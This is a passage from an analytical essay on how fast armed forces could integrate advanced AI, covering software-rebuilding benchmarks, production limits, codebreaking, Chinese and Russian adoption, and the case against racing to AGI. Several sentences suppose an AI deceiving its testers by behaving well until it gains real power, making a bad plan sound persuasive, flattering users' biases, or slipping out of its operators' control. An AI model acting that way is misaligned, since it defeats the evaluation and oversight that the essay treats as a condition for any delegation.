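| Learning by people | Training crews, finding out when a tool fails | Teach each person individually, reduce the number who need training | Practice as a unit, experience of real failures |
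| Permission | Appropriations, secrecy, export licences, rules for using force | Prepare the case and predict the consequences | The decision itself |

Most real obstacles combine work that an AI could do with decisions that people must make. The security review of the ship-matching tool, for example, consists mostly of waiting in queues. An AI could write a perfect file overnight, but the file would still wait behind everyone else's. The queue could disappear if the AI also did the reviewing official's checking, but the official would first have to allow it.

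### Rebuilding old software

The most encouraging recent evidence concerns software. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the evaluation group METR, an AI model has to write a working replacement for a program without seeing its source code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, and its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

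Models have improved quickly on the benchmark. Leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 scored 56% when the benchmark came out, but that every model failed on the most complex programs.

Hobbyists who reconstruct video games' source code from the finished product have seen a similar change. Each game used to take a group of volunteers years, but in October a website that coordinated such projects closed because AI had made the work so easy, according to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026). The site's administrator still thought that good results needed human guidance and code review, and complained that people were rushing out "half-baked" versions that barely worked.

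Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on old military systems, so any conclusion about them is an inference, but the benchmark's conditions are a useful guide. Epoch AI gave the models documentation, sample tests and a copy of the original program that they could run without limit, and counted a task as solved only if the new program's output matched the original's exactly. An old supply database could meet those conditions, since a unit could run the old and new versions side by side until their outputs matched. A ship's missile-control system is much harder, because it has to respond to radar signals within a fraction of a second and the Navy can't fire thousands of missiles to compare the results.

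Military code is also mostly private, whereas the models may have seen the benchmark's open-source programs during training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the result. But models do worse on unfamiliar business software. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the best model completed 38.8% of attempts at ten tasks taken from companies' private code. Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) tested six leading models on Epoch AI's own work in November, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

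The models of late 2026 could therefore probably connect or replace much of the military's office, supply and planning software, if engineers checked the work. Superhuman AI should be able to handle far more complicated systems. It could also give the government leverage over contractors who refuse to open their interfaces, since the government could threaten to have their software rebuilt. But even if AI could rebuild the software, the contract might forbid it, and the new program would need its own authority to operate.

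### What a partial speed-up is worth

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the benefit of speeding up only part of a job:

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a third of a 36-month programme is intellectual work. If AI does that work infinitely fast, p/s falls to zero and the gain is 1 / (2/3) = 1.5, so the programme takes 24 months.

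Once AI is fast, making it even faster hardly shortens a programme. In calendar time, Claude rebuilt gotree between 24 and 204 times faster than Epoch AI's estimates for an engineer. If the intellectual third of the programme went 24 times faster, the whole programme would take 24.5 months. At 204 times faster, it would take 24.1 months. The total depends much more on what share of the work is intellectual.

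| Share of the 36 months that is intellectual work | Length if that work is 10 times faster | Length if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 25 months | 24 months |
| Two thirds | 14 months | 12 months |
| Nine tenths | 7 months | 4 months |

The optimists' best reply is that p isn't fixed, because AI can change the process as well as speed up one part of it. Suppose the 36 months consist of 12 for design and paperwork, 10 for production, 8 for live trials and 6 for approvals, one after another. The changes in the next table are cumulative.

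| Change | Total length |
|---|---|
| None | 36 months |
| AI does the design and paperwork at once | 24 months |
| Simulation replaces half the live trials | 20 months |
| The other trials run alongside production | 16 months |
| Robots work day and night, cutting production to 3 months | 10 months |
| Leaders cut approvals to 1 month | 5 months |

The programme is now about seven times faster, a far larger gain than the original calculation allowed. The figures are invented, but they show how each remaining obstacle matters more as others shrink. Cutting approvals by five months at the end of this sequence halves the programme's length, while the same cut at the beginning would have shortened it by only 14%. An armed force with superhuman AI would therefore lose more from slow approvals, relative to what it could achieve, than today's forces do.

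Some of these changes carry risks. The United States began producing the F-35 fighter while still testing it, then had to modify aircraft it had already built. Amdahl's law also covers only time savings. If AI designs a much better weapon, the military benefit may be far greater even if the weapon arrives hardly any sooner.

### Factories, laboratories and test ranges

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, accepts that AGI may come soon, but argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that once intelligence is plentiful, laboratories, production lines, test ranges and links to the battlefield will become the scarce inputs. An AI might propose a new material in seconds, but a laboratory has to make it and measure its properties. Engineers then have to test the weapon that uses it, and a factory has to retool. An AI designing weapons would also need reports from the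 front. Pilots' complaints about the early P-51 Mustang's range and performance at altitude led engineers to fit a better engine, and that change made the plane one of the most important fighters of the Second World War.

The military payoff would depend heavily on which inventions came first. Michael Horowitz told Schneider that AGI might be like having 10,000 tireless Einsteins, who could find materials that make aircraft harder to see on radar, better batteries for energy weapons, or new ways to detect submarines. But he thinks it is hard to predict which of these a country would get, or when. Inventions would also take very different amounts of physical work to deploy. A better way to analyse existing sonar recordings could reach a fleet as a software update, while a new radar-absorbing material would require a factory and months of work on each aircraft.

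MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, are much more optimistic about the pace of invention, and expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They too expect progress to be uneven, fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, and slower where experiments are expensive or take a long time. They therefore disagree with Lavelle mainly about how much physical testing future weapons will need and how soon robots will do it.

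Better AI should improve general-purpose robots, so their clumsiness, which Lavelle cites, is weak support for a long-term argument. AI could also design weapons that existing factories can make. But factories take time to expand. Even with full government backing, Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, begun in the spring of 1941, didn't reach its planned rate of a bomber an hour until 1944. A force using drones at Ukraine's current rate of 9,000 a day would need about 3.3 million a year.

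Situational Awareness argues that robot factories would build more robot factories, and that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy is nearly 14 times as large after a decade but only 14% larger after six months. A government could expand arms production faster than the economy grows by taking over civilian factories. But this argument mostly supports an overwhelming advantage after several years. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a lead of months could be decisive has to depend on something that requires much less construction.

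Lavelle's practical advice would help a country whether or not AGI arrives soon. He wants the Pentagon to buy a steady supply of cheap, short-lived weapons, which would keep factories busy and let designs change often. He would also expand production of uncrewed vehicles before their software is ready, so that better AI would have machines to run on. Outsiders could watch for such spending. If a government expects a sudden military payoff from AI but isn't adding test ranges or flexible factories, it either hasn't thought about production or is counting on a way around production limits.

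### People and permission

Superhuman AI could give every drone pilot excellent individual instruction and invent a new kind of jamming for each practice flight. But crews also have to practise with one another, and commanders have to see how a tool fails.

A more radical solution is to give the job to the AI, so that nobody has to learn it. A headquarters run by 20 people needs far less retraining than one run by 2,000. This removes more of the obstacle than better teaching would, but it requires someone to hand authority to the software.

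Permission is different because being more intelligent doesn't give an AI more authority. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the Covid vaccines. An American regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. No scientific discovery could have shortened that notice period. Similarly, an AI that writes a flawless budget request in December can't make Congress vote before October.

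AI could still make permission easier to get. It could find a lawful exemption that no official had noticed, or show an ally exactly which secrets a shared report would reveal. Evidence of a real danger might also persuade a legislature to act within days. These powers are considerable, but they depend on persuading people who can still refuse.

### Building a separate force

A government could avoid much of the retraining by building a new force alongside the old one. It might consist mainly of drones, with a few hundred people setting its aims and maintaining it. The new force would have no fighter pilots whose status the drones threatened and no old staff procedures to replace. The special air group that dropped the atomic bombs is a partial precedent, and the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth proposed in October could become a modern one.

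The new force would still need weapons, bases, fuel and an agreed place in war plans. If it operated in the same airspace as the old force, each would have to recognise the other's aircraft, so the old and new systems would again have to be connected. Giving the new force its own region or task would avoid this. For example, a drone force could be responsible for sinking ships in one strait while other units stayed out.

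Such a force would mainly save the time a military spends changing its habits, which was the slow step in adopting tanks and carriers. It would save little time where production is the slow step, and a rival might see the factories being built.

### Hacking and codebreaking

Cyber operations need little physical production and few people, and AI is already strong at the necessary skills. In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially have access to its most powerful abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

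Attackers who find a flaw in an armed force's software still have to reach the network, learn what each machine does and stay hidden until the right moment. Horowitz told Schneider that people overestimate how easily a state can break into a well-defended network and then "just flip a switch". His example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. That attack was very hard to carry out because the plant's control systems were cut off from the internet and the attackers needed detailed knowledge of the machinery.

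Much of that difficulty, however, came from the need for expert labour, which superhuman AI would make cheap. A state that could once afford a single operation like Stuxnet might attempt hundreds. It would still be hard to get into isolated networks and to predict the effect on equipment that the attackers couldn't copy and test. Horowitz's caution is therefore a good reason to doubt that the first attack would shut down a whole military, but a weaker reason to expect every attack to fail.

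Codebreaking needs even less access, because an intelligence agency may already have recordings of the encrypted messages. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that each company's tests of unreleased models had turned up flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet security now relies. These flaws are mathematical, so defenders can't remove them by correcting a programming error.

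OpenAI and Anthropic say their cryptography findings aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the official American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies are withholding their methods. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, neither they nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the discoveries break them or only weaken their foundations. No public evidence shows that anyone can now read a rival's military communications.

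Even with those limits, this is the best current example of AI bypassing the slow steps. Researchers at two companies made a discovery of great interest to intelligence agencies, and they did it without a military requirement, a new weapon or retrained soldiers. If a future discovery did break an important cipher, a small team could start using it at once.

Slow integration would then hurt the defender. Replacing the cryptography in millions of devices means finding every place that uses it, testing the substitute and keeping old equipment working in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of America's most sensitive systems to speed up too, and to make it easier to change algorithms again later (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant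 encryption*). Switching can't protect messages an enemy has already recorded. The agency warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to unlock it later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

Codebreaking can make existing forces much more effective within days, but a country without suitable forces might learn exactly what its enemy intends and still be unable to stop it. In 1942 a small group of American codebreakers worked out that Japan planned to attack Midway. Admiral Chester Nimitz could use the warning because he had three aircraft carriers with trained crews to send.

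### Lindsay on AGI and on war

Jon Lindsay, who wrote with Goldfarb about prediction and judgment, puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero" in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), if AGI means a single system that exceeds people in every kind of thinking. His main reason is that computers don't care about anything, so they can't make moral commitments or belong to a society as people do.

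That forecast is far too confident. An AI doesn't have to care about cryptography to find a flaw in a cipher, and AI found one in the year after the essay appeared. Caring may matter for some kinds of judgment, but Lindsay doesn't show that a system without it must fall short across nearly all intellectual work. The definition is also stricter than the military question requires, because an AI that was worse than people at diplomacy or moral reasoning could still transform weapons research.

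Lindsay's argument about integration doesn't depend on the forecast. AI runs on land, labour and capital, and it works best within stable institutions, which war breaks down. Sensors can observe and weapons can act automatically, but Lindsay argues that human judgment still has to guide the whole cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. The points about land, labour and capital agree with Lavelle's and would still hold after AGI arrived. The claim about judgment, which Lindsay also made with Goldfarb, is weaker because much judgment is a skill that an AI could learn.

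Three months before the war with Iran began, Lindsay also repeated the warning about long wars that AI fails to win. That warning has held up better than the forecast about AI.

### Whether leaders would delegate

If the remaining obstacles are mostly decisions, leaders could remove them by letting AI decide. They would have the strongest reason to do so if events moved too fast for them to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times faster while people think at their usual speed. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Leaders might still do better to agree with their rivals on ways to slow a crisis down than to delegate to AI.

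They would also have reasons to refuse, since officers would lose authority and legislators would lose control of public money. A dictator might be more willing, because a robotic army would, according to Situational Awareness, be perfectly obedient and remove the danger of a coup. But the dictator would have to trust the engineers who programmed it.

A sensible leader would want proof of competence first, and how long that takes varies greatly between tasks. Some cryptographic attacks are quick to verify. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code, which takes a few hours on a weaker version of HAWK, and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The same post warns that experts still need to check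 subtler results, such as Anthropic's faster attack on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher.

Command in war is at the other extreme. To be 95% confident that an AI makes a disastrous decision less than once in 1,000 battles, testers need about 3,000 battles without one. If each live exercise takes a week and ten can run at once, that takes nearly six years. A computer could simulate 3,000 battles in an afternoon, but the results would be only as good as the simulation's model of the enemy. An AI could also deceive its testers by behaving well until it had real power. A persuasive explanation from the AI would be weak evidence for its plan, since a superhuman system might be able to make a bad plan sound convincing.

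Leaders could delegate to AI in stages, starting with spare parts, then routes for supply convoys, then the defence of a ship against missiles, and compare its decisions with those of experienced officers at each stage. In peacetime this would take years if they required a good record at each stage before moving to the next. In a losing war they might skip stages, as Ukraine skipped much of its testing. A superhuman AI might justify the risk, but leaders would have to take it before anyone could know whether the AI was trustworthy.

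## How long a lead lasts when both sides are slow

A government that hands authority to AI cautiously, one stage at a time, can keep its advantage if its rival is just as cautious. The length of that advantage depends on three numbers. Suppose the leader gets a capability L months before the rival. A is the leader's integration time and B is the rival's. The leader has the capability in effective use from month A and the rival from month L + B, so the leader alone has it in use for

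L + B − A months

In the table, the leader's laboratories are a year ahead (L = 12).

| Leader's integration time (A) | Rival's integration time (B) | Leader has it in use | Rival has it in use | Leader's time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 36 months | Month 36 | Month 48 | 12 months |
| 36 months | 18 months | Month 36 | Month 30 | −6 months |
| 6 months | 36 months | Month 6 | Month 48 | 42 months |

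In the first case both forces are slow, and the leader's twelve-month lead starts three years later but is no shorter. In the second, the rival fields the capability first, although its laboratories were a year behind. In the third, a one-year lead in the laboratory becomes a lead of three and a half years in the field.

The formula also works for AI that keeps improving. At any moment the leader is using what its laboratories had A months ago, and the rival is using what the leader's laboratories had L + B months ago. The difference is L + B − A months of progress. A twelve-month gap may matter little in a war if progress is ordinary, but it could matter enormously if AI were speeding up its own development, as Aschenbrenner expects.

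### What the formula leaves out

Theft and copying shorten the lead, L. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese companies reportedly trained models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. In December 2025, the Pentagon told Congress that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the best American ones during 2024, according to DefenseScoop. If a rival steals a model three months after its completion and both sides take equally long to integrate it, the leader has the resulting capability to itself for three months instead of twelve.

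A rival can also shorten its integration time, B, by learning from the leader's mistakes. If that cut B from 36 months to 24, the leader's twelve-month lead would disappear (12 + 24 − 36 = 0). But a rival can copy only what it can observe. It can take apart a drone that crashes on its side of the front, but the reorganisation of a headquarters is much harder to see.

Countermeasures can end a lead before the rival has the capability itself. Suppose the leader starts using a new targeting system in month 36 and the rival has good decoys by month 40. The leader then has its full advantage for four months rather than twelve. A slow leader also gives the rival more time to prepare the decoys.

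Forces adopt new technology gradually. A few good units can have a large effect, as guided bombs did in 1991, so a leader may gain much of the benefit long before month A. The leader must then have time to exploit it. A one-year lead is long enough for a bombing campaign like the one against Iran, but not if the government must first spend two years building missiles.

### What China is buying

Most public evidence about China's integration time comes from purchasing notices issued by its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Many set delivery deadlines of three to six months. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

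Chinese units also request new models soon after their release. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and McFaul and Bresnick found that by March a unit in Anhui province wanted to connect DeepSeek's AI to a training range for hackers. If a request takes two months to issue and three to six months to fill, a trial would come five to eight months after a model's release. In November 2026, ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* described a congressional finding that the PLA had explored using four companies' models on isolated networks, partly to write software and run AI agents.

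Five to eight months is a reasonable guess for a trial but a poor estimate of B. Most of the purchases were small, and Probasco and colleagues say the records don't show whether the systems worked or whether units adopted them. American units can also get a trial quickly. China's three to six months isn't directly comparable with the Pacific officer's 22 to 30, because the first is for an experiment and the second is for a permanent programme.

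Chinese procurement also has obstacles. Many requests excluded companies less than three years old, although others specified models from DeepSeek, which started in 2023. CSET found that nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations with at least two AI contracts came from outside the traditional defence industry, but state companies and military-linked research institutes made up eleven of the top fifteen.

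### What Chinese officers worry about

Chinese military writers describe many of the problems that American auditors do. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 2024 and 2025. The Chinese writers complained that real-world data was scarce and poorly connected, especially for submarine warfare and air combat, and that officers didn't understand AI well enough to use its advice. The PLA already used the term "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises.

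An earlier review by CSET found similar complaints about data, testing and communications in 59 articles from 2020 to 2022. The repetition suggests that these problems last for years, but it is weak evidence about how quickly problems get solved, because researchers write mostly about what remains unsolved.

Some of the data may be false as well as scarce. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) warns of falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records in the PLA. A model trained on those records would rate neglected engines as being in good condition. The study, which draws on interviews with American, Asian and Australian personnel who have dealt with Chinese forces, also expects the PLA to have trouble striking targets that appear during a battle.

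"Peace disease" is a Chinese term for the way a military deteriorates when it hasn't fought for a long time. China's hasn't fought a war since 1979. CNAS's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019) describes Chinese work on AI war games, which can replace some of the missing experience. American forces have much more recent combat experience, but mostly against weaker opponents.

Central control is probably the hardest of these problems to fix. Commanders share authority with political commissars, and RAND expects this to slow decisions even if Beijing lets junior officers decide more for themselves. RAND also describes a possible partial reform in which senior commanders bypass the officers in between and give orders directly to lower units. AI would make that easier by letting one headquarters follow many more units.

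China's clearest advantage is in manufacturing. It dominates the world market for drones, and Steckler warns that mass-producing American autonomous drones would require non-Chinese parts that don't yet exist. China could therefore lengthen A by withholding parts, as well as shorten B with its own factories. For chips, though, China depends on the United States. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen NVIDIA H100s, which American law bars from export to China.

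### Russia's fast unit in a slow army

Russia's army generally adapts slowly, but the Rubicon centre, an elite drone organisation, adapts quickly. It gets equipment directly from manufacturers and reports problems straight back to them, which FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) credits with speeding up its innovation. Rubicon also pays about as much as Russia's special forces and can take the best drone crews from front-line units, according to Militarnyi's *Rapid Expansion Brings Systemic Problems to Russia’s Rubikon Center*.

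Those methods can produce one good organisation quickly, but an army can't improve as a whole by moving its best crews from one unit to another. Rubicon's performance is therefore a misleading guide to Russia's integration time, just as a special forces unit's would be to the US Army's.

Russia also saves time by building on other countries' work. Its developers adapt open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's LLaMA and those of the French company Mistral, and run them on their own servers, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. For a country that does this, L is little more than the time until somebody publishes a good enough model. Russia has concentrated on separate programs for particular battlefield jobs instead of one system that connects everything. Each program takes less work to adopt, though commanders may later find it hard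 to combine them.

In the drone war, Ukraine usually innovates first, but Russia is good at copying its innovations and producing them on a large scale, according to FPRI's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026). The same study finds that both armies still argue over whether drone units or ground commanders control different parts of the battlefield. Russia's armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 calls for AI in everything from air defence to nuclear forces, but Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that the Kremlin considers reliance on foreign AI unavoidable in the short term.

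### How little anyone knows about A and B

Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig thinks the military effect of AI depends mainly on assimilation. He told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, who quote him in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026), that even at a feast, if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat". Nobody has measured how quickly the United States or its rivals can assimilate AI. The extent of China's deployment is a state secret, and Reuters, in an investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post, couldn't establish whether all the products in Chinese patents and purchasing records existed.

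The next table therefore uses the same wide range for A and B. The ranges are judgements. The one-month figure is the Pentagon's target for new models, and the figures for a reorganised force come from the history of tanks and carriers.

| What the force has to integrate | A and B | Leader's time alone if L is one year |
|---|---|---|
| A new model in software it already uses | 1 to 12 months | 1 to 23 months |
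| A narrow tool used across the force | 2 to 5 years | −2 to 4 years |
| A complete reorganisation around AI | 15 to 25 years | −9 to 11 years |

The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because a task that is hard for one force tends to be hard for the other. Even so, a one-year lead in models gives a fairly dependable advantage only in the first row. In the other two, the difference between the forces' integration times can easily outweigh that lead, and public evidence isn't enough to tell which force integrates faster.

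The United States is probably faster at putting targeting software into use, because Maven is already widely used and has been used in a war. China is probably faster where the slow step is making drones, though both judgments are guesses. Probasco and colleagues similarly conclude that leading in AI models doesn't guarantee that American forces will lead in using them.

### Whether authoritarian states integrate faster

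The argument that China can adopt military AI faster starts with its leader's power to order it. Xi Jinping doesn't have to wait for an independent legislature to vote on a budget, and a Chinese company would find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse the military's terms. In July 2026 Xi called for wider use of AI and autonomous systems in defence, according to InternetUA's account of a Bloomberg report. An order like that can redirect money and factories quickly.

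Xi may also be quicker than democratic leaders to hand work to software, because he may not trust his generals. In January 2026 investigators began investigating the last two top Chinese officers with substantial operational experience. That left Xi running the Central Military Commission with one other member, a discipline official who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both come from Xi's distrust of the army's competence.

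The PLA officially rejects that idea. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles in its newspaper and found 45 in 2018 that gave human commanders the final say over AI, and 153 in 2025. The newspaper's coverage of AI also grew, but more slowly. But keyword counts measure the official line, which Xi could change.

The same distrust can slow integration. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall*, the RAND researcher Timothy Heath argues that regimes that fear a coup promote officers for loyalty and divide command between rivals. Subordinates also learn to withhold bad news. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) warns that Chinese planning software trained on censored reports could make Beijing overconfident about a war over Taiwan. In June the PLA's newspaper warned that AI models may also alter facts to suit their users' biases (Liu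 (2026), *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). American commanders face that danger too, but subordinates, auditors and journalists are freer to contradict them.

Past and present wars don't show a consistent authoritarian advantage. Nazi Germany made the best early use of tanks, while democratic Britain built the first effective radar network. Ukraine, an elected government under attack, usually innovates before Russia does. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The 30-Day problem* argues that democracies can also remove delays without giving up their checks on power, and that much of the American delay comes from queues and calendars that protect nobody's rights.

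The common claim is therefore about half right. Authoritarian governments have an advantage when the slow step is getting approval or producing equipment, but a disadvantage when integration depends on honest reports of failure and on junior officers who act without asking. This helps China more in building a large drone force than in learning to command one.

### What would improve the estimate

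Wang and colleagues suggest watching China's military exercises, new uncrewed systems, contracts, and transfers of military staff to civilian projects where they can learn to work with AI. Similar signs would help in assessing any country, but each can mislead.

| Indicator | What it would show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a model's release to operational use | How fast new software reaches users | A purchase or trial may look like routine use |
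| Units trained | How far a tool has spread | Units may exaggerate or falsify training |
| Systems used in exercises | Whether units can work with the tool | The organisers may have scripted the exercise |
| Repeat orders after a trial | Whether the buyer found the tool useful | Officials may reorder to avoid admitting failure |

Exercises are most informative when they include jamming and an opponent free to do the unexpected, and when the supplier's engineers are absent. Parades provide almost no evidence about B. China displayed uncrewed forces in Beijing in September 2025, but a vehicle can appear in a parade even if no unit knows how to fight with it.

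The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, so researchers who want to follow Chinese purchases need to save new requests when they appear.

Counts of trained units are especially useful because they can be used to estimate how long training the whole force will take. An army with 80 brigades that trains five every three months needs four years to train them all, or two years if it speeds up to ten every three months. Both estimates will be too low if the keenest brigades trained first, or if the later ones need equipment that factories haven't made yet.

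## What slow integration means for a race to AGI

A state races to AGI when it puts the speed of its own AI development ahead of other goals, including safety, so as to get there before a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the assumptions behind this policy. For war, the argument comes down to three premises:

1. AGI arrives at a recognisable moment, so one state clearly has it first.
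2. It soon gives that state a decisive advantage.
3. Second place is worth little, because the winner can keep the loser from catching up.

If all three are true, a state has good reason to hurry even at considerable risk. The argument also depends on AGI being feasible soon and on the rival pursuing it too, but how quickly armies adopt technology has no bearing on either.

| Premise | What slow integration weakens | What it leaves alone |
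|---|---|---|
| A recognisable moment | The military effects arrive over years, with no single date | An AI that visibly began to improve itself would still stand out |
| A decisive advantage soon | The word "soon", wherever a force has to build weapons or reorganise | Hacking, codebreaking, and a decisive advantage that comes later |
| Second place is worth little | A rival that integrates faster can overtake the leader | A lead that keeps growing inside the laboratories |

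The case for racing can survive without the first premise, because states may want to be ahead even if the race has no clear finish line. Slow integration weakens the second premise most, but an advantage that arrives late may still be decisive.

Second place is worth more if the leader's advantage shrinks over time than if it grows. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* models two competing economies and finds that either can happen. In some cases, the spread of technology and the slow adjustment of capital erode an early lead. In others, the lead compounds until even a modest one becomes extreme dominance. Slow adoption makes a lead more likely to shrink if the feedback runs through the whole economy, because the leader can't reinvest gains it hasn't made yet. It has much less effect if the feedback comes from AI improving AI inside a few data centres.

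### Competing on adoption

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a September 2025 essay for Foreign Affairs, that Washington should compete on adopting AI rather than race to AGI. They point out that researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the race would end. They also compare AI with the petrol engine. A German, Nicolaus Otto, built the first modern one in 1876, but the American company Ford dominated the early car market because it had better production, not better engines.

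Horowitz and Kahn want the government to train its staff to use AI, modernise its data and computing, and spend billions of dollars buying AI over the next few years, especially for the Pentagon. China already has a programme for widespread use of AI across its industries by 2027. Horowitz and Kahn don't propose to give up on more advanced AI, and they note that many policies, such as investment in research and electricity, help with both developing AI and putting it to use.

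Part of their case looks weaker now. They thought superhuman AI was unlikely to be close because the models of 2025 still reasoned shallowly and generalised poorly. Fifteen months later, models finish day-long software jobs and find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. But their advice on adoption doesn't depend on that forecast, because slow adoption means missing out on more as models improve.

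Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, compares the consequences of each policy if it proved wrong. A sprint to AGI would require the United States to put AI ahead of every other long-term defence investment, perhaps even its next fighter aircraft. If AGI failed to appear, the country would have wasted hundreds of billions of dollars while China strengthened its industrial lead. If the government dismissed AI as a bubble and was wrong, it would have to catch up at even greater expense. Webster prefers a marathon focused on adoption, because Washington could speed up or slow down as the evidence changed.

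That flexibility helps only if there is time to use it. A government could speed up drone production after seeing a rival's new factories, but it might get no such warning of a cyberattack.

### Fearon on countermeasures

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the second premise even for AI far more capable than people. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear weapons broke the link between a country's size and its safety. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade. AGI would change this only if it could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop practically all of them from reaching their targets.

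Fearon lists countermeasures to both, many of them available to a state without AGI. It can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, move its missiles around, and hide them among decoys. A general can choose between plans by tossing a coin in a private room, and no AI could predict the result. If missile defence became almost perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, seemingly in part because it worries about American missile defences.

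Fearon also suggests protecting launch orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. A codebreaking breakthrough like the one AI companies announced in December wouldn't defeat a properly random table used only once, because there would be no pattern to find.

These countermeasures limit the advantage that AGI could bring, and would do so even if the leader integrated its AI overnight. Slow integration gives the rival time to put them in place. But the rival's armed forces may also be slow, and Fearon accepts that the speed of implementation could matter. Some of his countermeasures, such as hidden bombs in foreign cities or missiles that nobody can redirect after launch, would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

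This argument is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon concedes that the first state to use AGI well on the battlefield might take territory from them, and he gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could help the attacker.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that anyone can list what a superintelligence couldn't do. They compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it isn't evidence that a disarming attack would work. An attacker would also need to be almost sure of success, despite being unable to rehearse the attack against the real target.

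### Whether racing still pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that winning a race to AGI is worth less than the racers think. They suggest that a decisive advantage may require a large gap in AI capability. For example, a state with AI at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Large gaps are hard to keep because rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. The leader might also lose control of its own AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. Slow integration is only one part of their argument, and they support it with the history of electricity and the need to manufacture drones and other weapons in large numbers.

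The paper presents the argument as a game between two states. The table shows one state's payoffs, first as supporters of racing see them and then with the paper's corrections.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State races | 4, corrected to 3 | 2, corrected to 1 |
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |

With the original payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. The corrections lower the payoff from a mutual race, because of its catastrophic risks, and from racing alone, because a decisive advantage is less certain. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back then have equal payoffs.

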